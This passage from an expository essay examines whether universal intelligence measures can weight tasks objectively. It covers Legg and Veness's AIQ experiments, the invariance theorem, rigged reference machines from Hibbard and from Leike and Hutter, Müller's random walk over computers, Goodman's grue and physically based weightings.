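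In 2011, two groups published results from practical tests based on these ideas. Both tested small learning programs, much simpler than today's AI models. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built their test from random programs. Working out the complexity of even a short program takes a great deal of computation. According to Legg and Veness, the C-test required more than two trillion program runs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program. They avoided this calculation by generating programs one random symbol at a time until an end marker came up. This method rarely produces long programs, so the sampling itself gives shorter programs more weight, and an agent's score is its average reward.

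Legg and Veness used BF, a tiny programming language with eight commands, and added a ninth that produces a random symbol. Each program was a game. In every round, it could read the agent's past actions, then produced an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps in a round, which left about 90% of the programs. They also ran each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero. They called the score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

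After 100,000 rounds per game, the agents ranked as follows:

| Rank | Agent | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by building a model of the game and simulating possible futures |
| 2 | HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ) but adjusts its own learning rate |
| 3 | Q(λ) | Works like Q(0) but also credits earlier actions for a reward |
| 4 | Q(0) | Learns how good each action is in each situation |
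| 5 | Freq | Usually picks the action with the best average reward and ignores observations |
| 6 | Random | Picks actions at random |

Legg and Veness expected this order. All the agents except MC-AIXI played 10,000 sampled programs in each test. In shorter games, MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learned slowly, while the others stayed in the same order.

Legg and Veness then modified the language. They tried 2, 10 and 20 possible symbols for each memory cell instead of the original five. They also used more cells for the observation, swapped the order of the reward and the observation, and allowed more computing time. Larger sets of symbols slowed every agent's learning, but the results were otherwise much the same. But these are all small changes to one language, and Legg and Veness describe their evidence as a single data point.

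The ranking also provides little support for simplicity weighting in particular. Q(0) is Q(λ) with λ set to 0, and Legg and Veness searched for the settings that gave each agent its best score. Apart from sampling error, Q(λ) could therefore hardly have scored lower than Q(0) under this or almost any other weighting. A better test of the weighting would compare agents that are good at different tasks.

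### People and Q-learning

People and simple learning programs are good at different things. Legg and Hutter wondered whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) compared 20 people with Q-learning, the method behind three of the agents in the table. The people were staff and PhD students from a university department, aged 20 to 50.

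They played a game on a board of connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around the board in a repeating pattern and left positive or negative rewards in the cells they visited. The player could see the whole board but didn't know which character was which, and had to work out where Good would go next. Each person made a total of 350 moves across seven boards of three to nine cells, and Q-learning played the same boards. The average reward per move could range from −1 to 1.

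| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between reward and complexity | −0.26 | −0.44 |

The difference between the averages could easily be due to chance (p = 0.51). People and Q-learning both did worse when the characters' pattern was more complex, as measured by how far a standard compression program could shrink it. The effect was stronger for Q-learning. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest this may be because people carried over what they had learned from one board to the next, while Q-learning started afresh each time.

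A longer experiment supports using compression to measure complexity. In his master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) had Q-learning play 300 random boards for 10,000 moves each. Q-learning's reward fell as complexity rose. Complexity made almost no difference to three agents that didn't learn: one that moved at random, one that followed Good whenever it could, and one that knew Good's next move in advance. This suggests that the measure captures how hard a pattern is to learn, at least for Q-learning.

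Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test wasn't general enough, rather than that Q-learning was as intelligent as their participants, because they didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent. Some features of the test did favour Q-learning. The researchers had chosen its settings from 400 combinations after trying each one on 1,000 random boards, and Good and Evil followed their patterns without reacting to the player. Legg and Veness also suspected that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people.

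The test was also only loosely based on simplicity weighting. Short patterns were more likely than long ones on each board, but the seven boards counted equally, and all were versions of one game. The result is therefore weak evidence of how people would score on universal intelligence itself.

Still, the researchers rejected the result because they judged the test by their existing belief that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. Rejecting a result merely because it is surprising requires an idea of intelligence that doesn't come from program length, so someone who thinks that simplicity gives the true scale has no grounds to do so.

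### The hundred-bit objection

Alexander objects that universal intelligence is biased towards simple environments. He says an agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, which is about twelve characters of ordinary text. There are only finitely many of these, and infinitely many that are more complex. He proposes comparing agents by having the environments vote, instead of using a weighted sum. Legg and Hutter also say that short programs contribute by far the most to the score, but they mention this as a convenience for estimating it.

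One reply is that 100 bits can describe more than it seems. BF has ten symbols, counting the random command and the end marker. If all ten are equally likely, each takes about 3.3 bits, so 100 bits is about 30 symbols. Among the games they sampled, Legg and Veness found those with fewer than five symbols not very interesting, and many of those with around 30 symbols incomprehensible.

Long programs may also have more total weight than Alexander suggests, because there are so many of them, though each has a tiny weight. When Legg and Veness generated 200,000 usable programs, almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had twenty or more. In other languages, long programs could have much more of the weight. If every program starts with a header that gives the length of the rest in a standard compact code, Elias delta, then programs with at least 128 bits after the header have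 an eighth of the total weight. Halving the weight with each bit therefore doesn't by itself make long programs negligible, though the figure would be different for universal intelligence, which counts only the shortest program for each environment.

A short program can also create a hard task. A program that generates random mazes needs only a few more bits to make a maze with a million cells than one with a hundred. The larger maze is much harder to solve, but its weight is only slightly smaller.

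None of these replies helps with tasks that depend on many arbitrary facts. A program for a French test must contain the meanings of thousands of words, and no short rule generates them. If it needs 100,000 more bits than a maze program, the maze gets 2^100,000 times as much weight as the French test. Someone who wants a measure that makes no reference to humans may think this is right, because French is a local custom, and an agent that learns well in general could learn it if it had to.

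Legg and Hutter claim that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. But a high score doesn't guarantee success at any particular complex task. An agent that failed the French test completely would lose at most the weight of that one environment, which is far too small for any practical test to detect. The failure would noticeably lower its score only if the same weakness also showed up in simpler tasks.

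## Is there one correct measure of simplicity?

On an ordinary computer, a French test needs a much longer program than a maze does. But the French test has the shorter program on a machine with a French dictionary in its memory and a one-bit command for running the test. Simplicity can therefore give a natural weighting of tasks only if there is a reason to prefer one reference machine, or one group of machines, to the others.

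### The invariance theorem

Defenders of simplicity usually reply that a translator between machines, also called an *interpreter*, limits how much the choice can matter. If the shortest program for an object is 40 bits long on machine V, and an interpreter that lets machine U run V's programs is 200 bits long, the shortest program on U can't be longer than 240 bits. In general:

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

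Here c is the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every object x. An interpreter in the other direction gives a similar limit, so the two complexities never differ by more than a constant. This is the *invariance theorem*, which Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov published independently in the mid-1960s.

Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a machine non-arbitrarily, as Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen report in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025). But he expected the complexities on reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. His example was the text of *War and Peace*, which takes up several million bits even when compressed, so a few hundred more or less make no practical difference.

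The choice of programming language can greatly affect a simplicity weighting, because a change of c bits in a task's complexity changes its weight by a factor of 2ᶜ. Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* gives a realistic value for c. Tromp designed a very small programming language for measuring complexity and used a version of it to write an interpreter for BF, the language that Legg and Veness adapted for their test. The interpreter is 829 bits long, or about 104 characters. When a tester moves from BF to Tromp's language, the interpreter guarantees only that no task's weight will shrink by a factor of more than 2⁸²⁹, a number with 250 digits.

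If every weight shrank by the same factor, no ranking would change, but the theorem allows one task to become more complex while another becomes simpler. Agent P in the earlier example beat agent Q because a 10-bit environment counted 32 times as much as a 15-bit one. Suppose another machine has a 14-bit program for the second environment and still needs 10 bits for the first. The first environment now counts only 16 times as much. P's total is 16 × 0.60 + 0.10 = 9.70 and Q's is 16 × 0.57 + 1.00 = 10.12, so the one-bit change puts Q ahead of P.

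### Why prediction is safer

The theorem works well for *Solomonoff induction*, though it was never meant to guarantee stable rankings of agents. Solomonoff induction is a theoretical method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if a program without any randomness generates a sequence of 0s and 1s, the number of wrong predictions is at most roughly the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence. Moving from BF to Tromp's language would raise this limit by roughly 829 errors, which hardly matters over a billion predictions.

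Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a sufficiently poor choice of machine can make the limit on errors as high as one likes. But the limit is finite for any particular machine and computable sequence, because each error reduces the weight of the programs that predicted wrongly, until the evidence outweighs the starting weights.

The universal intelligence score is a weighted sum over all environments, and the weights are fixed from the start. Nothing that happens in one environment gives a reason to reduce another's weight. A longer test would estimate the sum more precisely, but it wouldn't change the weights.

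### A machine built for chess

Hibbard proved in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009) that a universal machine can give any chosen environment half of the total weight, by describing such a machine. Suppose the chosen environment is a game of chess. The machine runs the game when the program is the single bit 1. If a program starts with ten zeros, the machine ignores them and treats the rest as an ordinary universal machine would. Programs that start with one to nine zeros followed by a 1 do nothing.

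This machine can still run every program, so it is universal. The chess environment has a one-bit program and a weight of one half. All the other environments need at least ten extra bits, so their weights add up to at most 1/1,024. An agent's universal intelligence is therefore half its result at chess plus, at most, about 0.001. If Deep Blue usually beat the opponent in the chess program, it would get nearly the highest possible score on this machine, even though Legg and Hutter consider its intelligence very low.

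Adding more zeros can make the share of the other environments arbitrarily small, so there is no limit to how one-sided the measure can become. Hibbard concluded that Legg and Hutter's measure needs some restriction on the machine to be unbiased.

### Heaven, hell and doing nothing

Leike and Hutter extend this result to AIXI, the agent that is supposed to have the highest possible score. They use a slightly broader class of environments than Legg and Hutter do, and scale each agent's total reward to between 0 and 1.

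The basic step is to mix a chosen environment into an existing weighting. A tester takes a weighting that gives every environment some weight, multiplies all the weights by 0.001, and adds 0.999 to the weight of the chosen environment. Every environment still has some weight and the total is still at most 1, so the new weighting is just as universal as the original, and some universal machine produces it.

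In one example, the rewards in the chosen environment depend entirely on the agent's first action. One action leads to "heaven", where the reward is always 1, and the other leads to "hell", where it is always 0. An agent that always starts with the action leading to heaven scores more than 0.999, and one that always starts with the other scores less than 0.001. Everything the agent does later, in this environment and all the others, changes its score by less than 0.001.

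A tester can easily defeat AIXI this way by working out which action it takes first and making that action lead to hell. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. AIXI still has the highest score on its own machine, which differs from the tester's.

Leike and Hutter also rig the weighting that AIXI itself uses to decide what to do, giving it what they call a "dogmatic prior". They start with any fixed rule that a program could follow, such as "do nothing". They then add an environment that behaves like the original mixture of all environments as long as the agent obeys the rule, but sends it to hell the first time it disobeys.

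Suppose this threatening environment has a weight of 0.5 and the original mixture has a weight of 0.005. While AIXI obeys, both predict the same observations, so AIXI can't learn whether the threat is real. The threat remains 100 times as likely as the alternative. If AIXI disobeys, it can expect a reward of at most 1/101, slightly less than 0.01. It will therefore keep obeying as long as it expects obedience to earn more than 0.01.

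In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent gets a point for each bit it predicts correctly. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior in favour of a rule that predicts only every third bit correctly would follow that rule indefinitely. It would earn a third of the points, which is worse than random guessing.

Two results about universal intelligence follow. If the rule scores close to the minimum on an ordinary machine, an AIXI that is dogmatic about the rule will too. If a tester uses the dogmatic weighting for the measure instead of for AIXI, the rule itself will score close to the maximum. "Do nothing" can thus be almost the most intelligent policy. Its score doesn't have to be high in absolute terms, but the tester can make any other agent's lead over it as small as desired.

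Another of their machines gives every agent the same score, just as the equal weighting in the no-free-lunch theorems does. It applies when only a fixed number of steps count, say 1,000, and the agent chooses between two actions at each step. Every program on this machine starts with 1,000 extra bits, one for each step, which determine whether the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one. All patterns of swaps have the same weight, so whatever the agent does, the environment is equally likely to receive any sequence of actions.

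Extra exploration can free AIXI from a dogma, but Leike and Hutter warn that the agent may have to take actions that it expects to be dangerous or to greatly reduce its reward. Exploration also doesn't help a tester, who still has to decide what to count.

According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists of Kolmogorov complexity generally prove only theorems that hold on every machine. A tester who followed the same rule to avoid the problem could not rank agents at all. Leike and Hutter prove that if two agents' scores differ in any environment, each agent beats the other in some computable environment, and a machine can give that environment nearly all the weight.

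### A random walk among computers

These machines look contrived, so a defender of simplicity might hope to exclude them. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to define contrived machines mathematically. He starts with a string of a million random bits. On an ordinary computer, which he calls U_nice, the shortest program for this string is almost certainly about a million bits long, and random input has a chance of around 2^(−1,000,000) of producing it. He then describes U_bad, which prints the string when it receives the single bit 0. If the input starts with 1, U_bad runs the rest as U_nice would. On U_bad, random input has at least a one-half chance of producing the string.

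Both computers are universal, but U_bad needs only one extra bit to imitate U_nice, while U_nice needs the whole million-bit string to imitate U_bad. Müller suggested that unnatural computers in general might be hard to imitate.

To turn this into a measure, he imagined a random walk among universal computers. A computer receives a random bit, and it may then respond to later input as a different computer would. U_bad, for example, turns into U_nice after it reads a 1. If one of the two bits would make the computer lose its universality, the walk takes the other. If U_nice and U_bad were the only two computers, the walk would go straight from U_bad to U_nice and almost never return. The share of time the walk spent at each computer could then serve as that computer's weight. Google originally ranked web pages in a similar way, by imagining a reader who follows links at random.

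But Müller proved that no such long-run shares exist for the set of all universal computers. He constructed an infinite sequence of computers M₁, M₂, M₃, … in which each computer Mᵢ reads i bits. If all the bits are 0, Mᵢ becomes an ordinary universal computer. Otherwise, it becomes Mᵢ₊₁.

The chance of moving from M₁ to M₂ is 1/2, from M₂ to M₃ it is 3/4, from M₃ to M₄ it is 7/8, and so on. The chance of staying in the sequence forever is the product of these probabilities, about 0.29. The walk can reach M₁ from any universal computer, so it always has some chance of entering the sequence and never leaving. In the long run, the share of time it spends at any particular computer falls to zero. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus because each computer in the sequence mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

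Young proves that averaging over universal machines with other weights doesn't narrow the choice, at least for predicting sequences. Any weighted average over all universal machines is the same as the weighting that some single universal machine would produce, and the weighting from any single machine is also such an average, so choosing how to average leaves the same options as choosing a machine.

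### Renaming the objects

Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. Suppose someone swaps every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0 in the output of every computer. Any computer that could imitate another with the input 110 can still do so after the swap. The same is true of any other one-to-one renaming that a program can carry out. The walk depends only on which computers imitate which, so a string and its renamed version must have the same probability. Every string has infinitely many renamed versions, and infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to one.

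The walk does settle down when it is restricted to some smaller sets of computers. In one of Müller's examples, each computer in the set returns to a standard computer whenever a certain sequence of bits appears in its input. But someone has to choose the sequence and the standard computer. Renaming the outputs of the computers in any set that works also gives another set that works equally well.

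Müller illustrates this with a box of gas. To measure the complexity of the gas's state, a physicist has to write the state as a string of bits, and could list the particles' positions before their velocities or the other way round. The choice affects the complexity of the string. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will face the same ambiguity, and he expects them all to fail.

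His theorems establish this only for methods based on how computers imitate one another. The wider conclusion rests on an argument that assumes no way of naming the objects is better than another. If the objects are tasks, a renaming could swap the code for noughts and crosses with the code for a game without any pattern. If noughts and crosses really is simpler, something other than the computers' ability to imitate one another must explain why.

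*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes a related but more hopeful point. It argues that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a scheme for encoding other machines, and that it is easier to argue that an encoding is intuitively natural than that a machine is.

### Short compilers

A more practical defence is that reasonable machines have short compilers for one another. A compiler here is any program that lets one machine run another's programs. Hibbard's chess machine might fail this test, because an ordinary machine needs all the rules of chess to imitate it. Leike and Hutter consider a version of the test that requires short compilers in both directions between a candidate machine and a reference machine. They calculate upper limits for two of their own rigged machines:

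| Rigged machine | Bits needed to run it on the ordinary machine | Bits needed to run the ordinary machine on it |
|---|---|---|
| All agents tie for m steps | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| A chosen rule is within ε of the best | K(U) + K(rule) + K(ε) + a constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |

K(U) is the length of the shortest program that makes the ordinary machine simulate itself. On Tromp's machine, K(U) is at most 232 bits. K(rule), K(m) and K(ε) are the lengths of the shortest programs for the rule and the numbers m and ε.

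"Do nothing" passes the test easily because it is one of the shortest possible rules, and a margin such as ε = 1/1,024 also has a short description. In the other direction, the compiler is 10 bits long plus a constant whose value Leike and Hutter don't give. Unless that constant is large, the compiler for the rigged machine could well be shorter than Tromp's 829-bit interpreter for BF. A limit strict enough to exclude the rigged machine might therefore exclude BF too, although nobody designed BF to favour a particular agent.

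The test excludes Müller's U_bad because an ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it, and it would exclude a machine that favours an agent with a memorised French dictionary for the same reason. But it rules out only complicated biases. A simple bias can be as strong as the tester likes, since each extra bit in the shorter compiler halves the margin ε.

A tester could demand much shorter compilers, perhaps under ten bits. Two independently designed programming languages seem unlikely to meet this standard, and even a one-bit difference was enough to make P and Q change places.

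The test also needs a reference machine to start from. Two machines that both have chess built in can easily imitate each other, so each looks natural when the other is the reference. Leike and Hutter likewise object that the test merely moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that researchers agree on a machine that is a "Schelling point", a choice people can settle on because it stands out. It argues that the exact choice matters little as long as the other machines used in its proofs have short interpreters on that machine. This is reasonable for theorems about learning, where a small constant does little harm. Agreeing on a machine would make rankings of agents comparable, but it wouldn't give an outsider a reason to accept them.

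### The smallest machine

The smallest universal machine might stand out in this way. Hibbard (2015) mentions the idea of choosing the machine with the fewest internal states in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. But the number of states doesn't identify one machine, because a machine can have fewer states if it uses more symbols. Claude Shannon showed in 1956 that a universal machine needs only two states if it has enough symbols.

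Tromp's universal machine is a strong candidate for the smallest if size means the length of a description, since he can write it in 232 bits, but that count depends on his own notation. *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT* presents several other tiny machines, including Keraia, which encodes the same mathematical system, the lambda calculus, differently. Deciding which machine is smallest requires a language for describing them all, and choosing that language again raises the question of which measure of simplicity is correct.

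Stricter definitions of a universal machine don't do much to narrow the choice of measure either. Kolmogorov required only that a machine's shortest programs never be longer than another machine's by more than a constant. Solomonoff also required that it be able to run any other machine's programs unchanged after a fixed opening string. Bauwens and colleagues prove that, for the basic form of Kolmogorov complexity, both definitions allow the same measures. On any machine that meets Kolmogorov's condition, a program that starts with a long enough row of zeros is never the shortest program for any string. One can therefore use such programs to imitate a machine that meets Solomonoff's condition without changing the complexity of any string.

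Leike and Hutter suggest that their negative results could guide the search for a natural machine, because such a machine shouldn't be like the ones in their proofs. Leike's later thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds another bad case. Leike and Hutter have a reason to reject the machine on which all agents tie that doesn't depend on the ranking, because its shortest program is longer than the agent's whole lifetime. The dogmatic machine doesn't have this defect. A tester who rejects it because it makes "do nothing" look intelligent is using an existing idea of intelligence to choose the machine, much as Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did when they rejected their own test's result.

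### Green and grue

Philosophers had a version of this dispute before anyone defined Kolmogorov complexity. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". But the first implies that the emeralds nobody examines before the date are blue.

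Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the language you start with. In English, "green" seems simpler because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But Goodman also defined "bleen", which applies to things examined before the date if they are blue and to other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" more complicated, because they would have to define it as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen".

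A reference machine has the same role as the language here. For example, a machine could lack a command for addition but have a one-bit command for the formula that continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58. On that machine, 58 would be a simpler answer than 10.

Goodman thought people should prefer "green" because it is better *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it successfully in many past predictions. This may be a good reason to use familiar programming languages, but it makes the measure depend on human history, which a measure based on program length was supposed to avoid.

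The philosopher David Lewis gave a different answer in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), arguing that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, while a green emerald and a blue one don't resemble each other merely because both are grue. He thought mass and charge were plausible examples of perfectly natural properties. The longer it takes to define another property in terms of perfectly natural ones, the less natural that property is.

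Lewis had a problem very similar to Müller's. He wanted to define the laws of nature as part of the system of truths that best combines simplicity with information. But someone could take any theory, however complicated, and invent a predicate F that applies to all things in the worlds where the theory is true and to nothing else. They could then state the whole theory as "everything is F", which is as short as a theory can be. This shortens the theory in the same way that U_bad shortens the program for the million-bit string to one bit. Lewis's solution was to measure simplicity only in a language whose basic words refer to perfectly natural properties.

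If Lewis is right, Müller's argument from renaming is weaker, because some names would be better than others. A machine with a million random bits built in could be objectively unnatural, not just unnatural relative to another machine. This could settle some rankings, since a justification doesn't have to fix every weight to do that.

But Lewis's theory is about the properties of things in the world, and a computer's basic operations are steps such as copying a symbol or testing whether two bits are equal. It isn't clear that any of these operations is more natural than the others in his sense. Tromp's language has no built-in numbers and BF has no built-in functions, and neither omission seems to be a mistake about what the world contains.

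Even an agreed list of basic commands wouldn't determine the lengths of programs, because each command also needs a code. Suppose there are eight commands and each has a three-bit code, so any program of ten commands is 30 bits long. Another designer gives one command a one-bit code and the other seven four-bit codes. A program that repeats the favoured command ten times is now 10 bits long, while a program of ten other commands is 40 bits long. If each extra bit halves a program's weight, the two programs had equal weight under the first code, but under the second the shorter one has about a billion (2³⁰) times as much. Natural properties could therefore rule out some commands without determining which of the rest should have the shortest code.

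Lewis expected physics to discover the perfectly natural properties, so his answer makes simplicity depend on what the world is like. Hibbard's practical proposal is similar. He recommends an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, because numerical variables describe much of the physical world and such a language would favour environments that resemble that world. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) goes further by taking the universe itself as the reference machine. It also reports that Solomonoff once found an objective universal device but rejected it because it contained no prior information. He thought a reference machine *should* reflect what its user already knows. That is sensible for someone making predictions, but it means two testers with different knowledge could rank the same agents differently.

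## Does the physical world determine which tasks count?

A tester who can't find a privileged computer can turn to the physical world, whose laws apply to every agent and don't depend on a programming language. The tester could weight each kind of problem by how often it occurs, or measure complexity by physical size instead of program length. Some researchers go further and define intelligence itself as a physical quantity, with units such as joules and bits.

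### Why real problems have patterns

If all problems are weighted equally, as in the no-free-lunch theorems, almost all of them have no pattern, but such problems seem to be rare in practice. Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick offer a physical explanation in *Why Does Deep and Cheap Learning Work So Well?* (2017). They ask how a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting a large set of numbers, can tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. A million-pixel picture in 256 shades of grey can take 256^1,000,000 forms. A list with a separate answer for each one would not fit in the observable universe, yet networks with a few million adjustable numbers do the task well.

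Lin and colleagues answer that the pictures come from a world with simple laws. Such laws can reduce the number of coefficients in a formula for the probability of each picture. The basic equations of physics multiply only a few quantities together, usually two to four. If the formula multiplies at most two pixel values at a time, it has about 500 billion coefficients. Physical influences are also *local*, meaning that a thing directly affects only what is next to it. If each pixel interacts only with the pixels above, below and beside it, about 4 million coefficients remain. The laws also have *symmetry*, since they are the same everywhere. If the formula treats every part of the picture alike, it needs only five coefficients.

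The paper also points to *compositionality*, meaning that complicated things often arise through a series of simple steps. A network with many layers can work back through the steps one at a time.

This partly provides the justification Wolpert asked for, because it gives a reason to expect some problems to be more common than others. But that reason applies to very broad classes of problem. A maze, a chess position and a French sentence all have plenty of structure, and locality and symmetry don't determine how much each should count.

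### Looking for simplicity in data

Another way to check whether real data are simple is to try compressing them. Suppose a million pictures are each labelled "cat" or "dog". If the labels were random, listing them would take a million bits. But if a program gets 95% of them right, the program and a list of its mistakes are enough to recover every label. The mistakes take about 286,000 bits, so with a program of 214,000 bits the total is 500,000. Few labellings can be compressed that far, because there are too few short descriptions. If all possible labellings were equally likely, the chance of getting one that could be would be at most about one in 2^500,000.

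Micah Goldblum and colleagues used this kind of argument in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023). They found that networks designed for images could also compress the labels in tables of data from unrelated fields, and that language models, even untrained ones with random settings, gave higher probabilities to simpler sequences. This suggests that many real problems share a kind of simplicity that one general method can exploit.

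Zenil and Delahaye (2009) compared real data with the output of random programs in *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World*. They took 2,000 small machines of each of three types: Turing machines, cellular automata and tag systems. They cut the machines' output into strings of four to seven bits and counted how often each string appeared. They did the same with random pictures from Wikimedia Commons, 100 human genes and 100 files from a hard drive. They then ranked the strings in each set by frequency and compared the rankings. They report correlations, as one would expect if simple strings were more common both in the world and in the output of random programs.

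This is weak evidence for a simplicity weighting. There are only 16 strings of four bits and 128 of seven. In *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012), Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues warn that the choice of machine can have a very large effect on the complexity of short strings. They estimated the output of all of the more than 25 trillion Turing machines with five states and two symbols. They report that the results seem stable as the machines get larger, but those machines all belong to one family.

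A simpler possible explanation for the correlations is that neighbouring bits tend to be alike. Most pixels in a photograph, for example, have the same colour as the pixel beside them. If each bit repeats the previous one 80% of the time, the string 0000 has a probability of 25.6% and 0101 has 0.4%, whether or not anything resembling a random program produced them. Comparing rankings also can't show that frequency halves with each extra bit of complexity, because rankings ignore the size of the differences.

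The choice of data matters as well. People upload photographs that they find worth seeing, and they rarely store random static. Zenil and Delahaye recognised part of this problem. They worried that researchers might define genes in a way that picks out the functional parts of DNA, so they also tested fragments of genes and got the same results. They also had to turn the four letters of DNA into 0s and 1s. They combined four ways of doing so, although there are six ways to give two letters a 1 and the other two a 0.

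Even perfect evidence about data wouldn't determine which tasks count, because the same data can be used for different tasks. A photograph of a street, for example, could be used to test whether a machine can count cars, guess the country or judge whether it is safe to cross.

### A world with other agents in it

For people and many animals, the most important part of the world is often other agents. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, object that weighting environments by simplicity gives those containing other agents almost zero probability on many reference machines. They compare this to designing an intelligence test for Mars. Adding realistic physics would not be enough, because a world can have realistic physics without containing other agents. They cite research in which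 chimpanzees and human children had similar skills with space, quantities and causes, but the children were better at dealing with others.

Their alternative is the *Darwin–Wallace distribution*, named after the two discoverers of natural selection. It starts with a simplicity weighting of environments, each with room for m agents, and a similar weighting of agents. A random environment receives m random agents, which act and collect rewards between −1 and 1. At each step, an agent may die, with a probability that depends on R, its average reward so far:

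d(R) = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε

If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, an agent with a perfect average has a 1% chance of dying at each step, and one with the worst possible average has an 11% chance. New agents replace the dead ones. The environment may also change completely at any step, with a small fixed probability c, so that agents gain little by specialising in one environment. After i steps, each agent π has some probability qᵢ(π) of being present. The probability of a complete environment, including its inhabitants, is:

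pᵢ = 2^(−K(μ)) × qᵢ(π₁) × qᵢ(π₂) × … × qᵢ(πₘ)

Here μ is the environment without its agents. A tester can replace Legg and Hutter's weights with these probabilities. As i increases, more of the weight should go to environments with capable inhabitants. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare this to the history of life, in which mammals were much less likely in the Precambrian than they are today.

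This makes social tasks count, but how much they count depends on the settings. In the example above, the best agents live for 100 steps on average and the worst for about nine. If all the new agents come from the starting distribution, selection can raise a good agent's share relative to a bad one's by a factor of at most about 11. An agent whose program is four bits longer starts with a share 16 times smaller, which is more than selection can make up. In the paper's other version, new agents come from the current distribution, so the advantage can build up over time. Neither version has mutation or inheritance, so a complicated agent can't develop gradually from simpler ones.

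Hernández-Orallo and colleagues admit that their proposal gives "infinitely many definitions", because the tester has to choose m and i as well as the reference machine. The tester also has to choose the probabilities of death and of a new environment. The researchers add that some reference machine would turn the ordinary simplicity weighting into roughly the same distribution, but finding that machine would be about as hard as defining the distribution.

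Nobody can calculate the distribution exactly, so they suggest approximating it with tests. A first generation of agents interacts, the best performers stay, and later candidates face them. A follow-up, *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012), notes that testers can add agents to an environment this way only after assessing the agents' intelligence. The process can start without that assessment, but then the first set of opponents may affect which agents survive.

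The minority game, in which players choose between two sides and those on the less popular side win, shows how much opponents can matter. Suppose one of three players always chooses A. That player wins every round if the other two always choose B, but loses every round once one of them switches permanently to A. *Intelligent systems in the context of surrounding environment* reports simulations of a game of this kind and concludes that nobody can predict whether an agent will succeed without knowing its competitors.

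### The universe as a computer

Eray Özkural's *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* offers a more direct way to avoid choosing a reference machine. Every bit takes up physical space, so Özkural measures the complexity of a message by the volume of the smallest physical device that can send it. The device might emit photons of different frequencies, with each frequency standing for a symbol. A device with volume V has a weight proportional to e^(−λV), so the weight falls as the volume grows, and λ controls how fast.

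This approach has one advantage over measures based only on how computers imitate one another. Müller's argument relied on being able to rename a computer's outputs without changing anything that matters. But a blue photon carries more energy than a red one, so a device that sends blue light differs physically from one that sends red light.

The proposal still doesn't determine the weights, because they depend heavily on the choice of λ. Suppose the smallest devices for two messages have volumes of 10 and 12 cubic micrometres. If λ is 1 per cubic micrometre, the first device has about 7.4 times the weight of the second. If λ is 1 per cubic metre, their weights are almost identical. Özkural prefers Planck units, which are based on constants of nature rather than human measures. But a cubic micrometre contains more than 10⁸⁶ Planck volumes, so with λ equal to 1 in those units, the second device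 would have practically no weight compared with the first. Özkural calls 1 an unbiased choice, but adds that a smaller value may be preferable for physical reasons.

Özkural lists six alternatives to volume. They are based on the energy a device uses or on its *action* (energy multiplied by time), and some also count the energy or action needed to build it. These measures could easily rank messages differently. One message might need a tiny device that uses a lot of energy, and another a larger device that uses very little.

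The definition covers every device that the laws of physics allow, so it doesn't depend on current technology. Any value an engineer could measure would depend on it, though, because today's smallest device gives only an upper limit. Location can matter too. Near a pulsar, a star that flashes at regular intervals, a small mirror could send out a steady series of flashes, while a device elsewhere would need its own clock and light source. Özkural suggests that one might exclude the mirror by requiring devices to work without any input, which is a sensible rule but one that people would have to choose.

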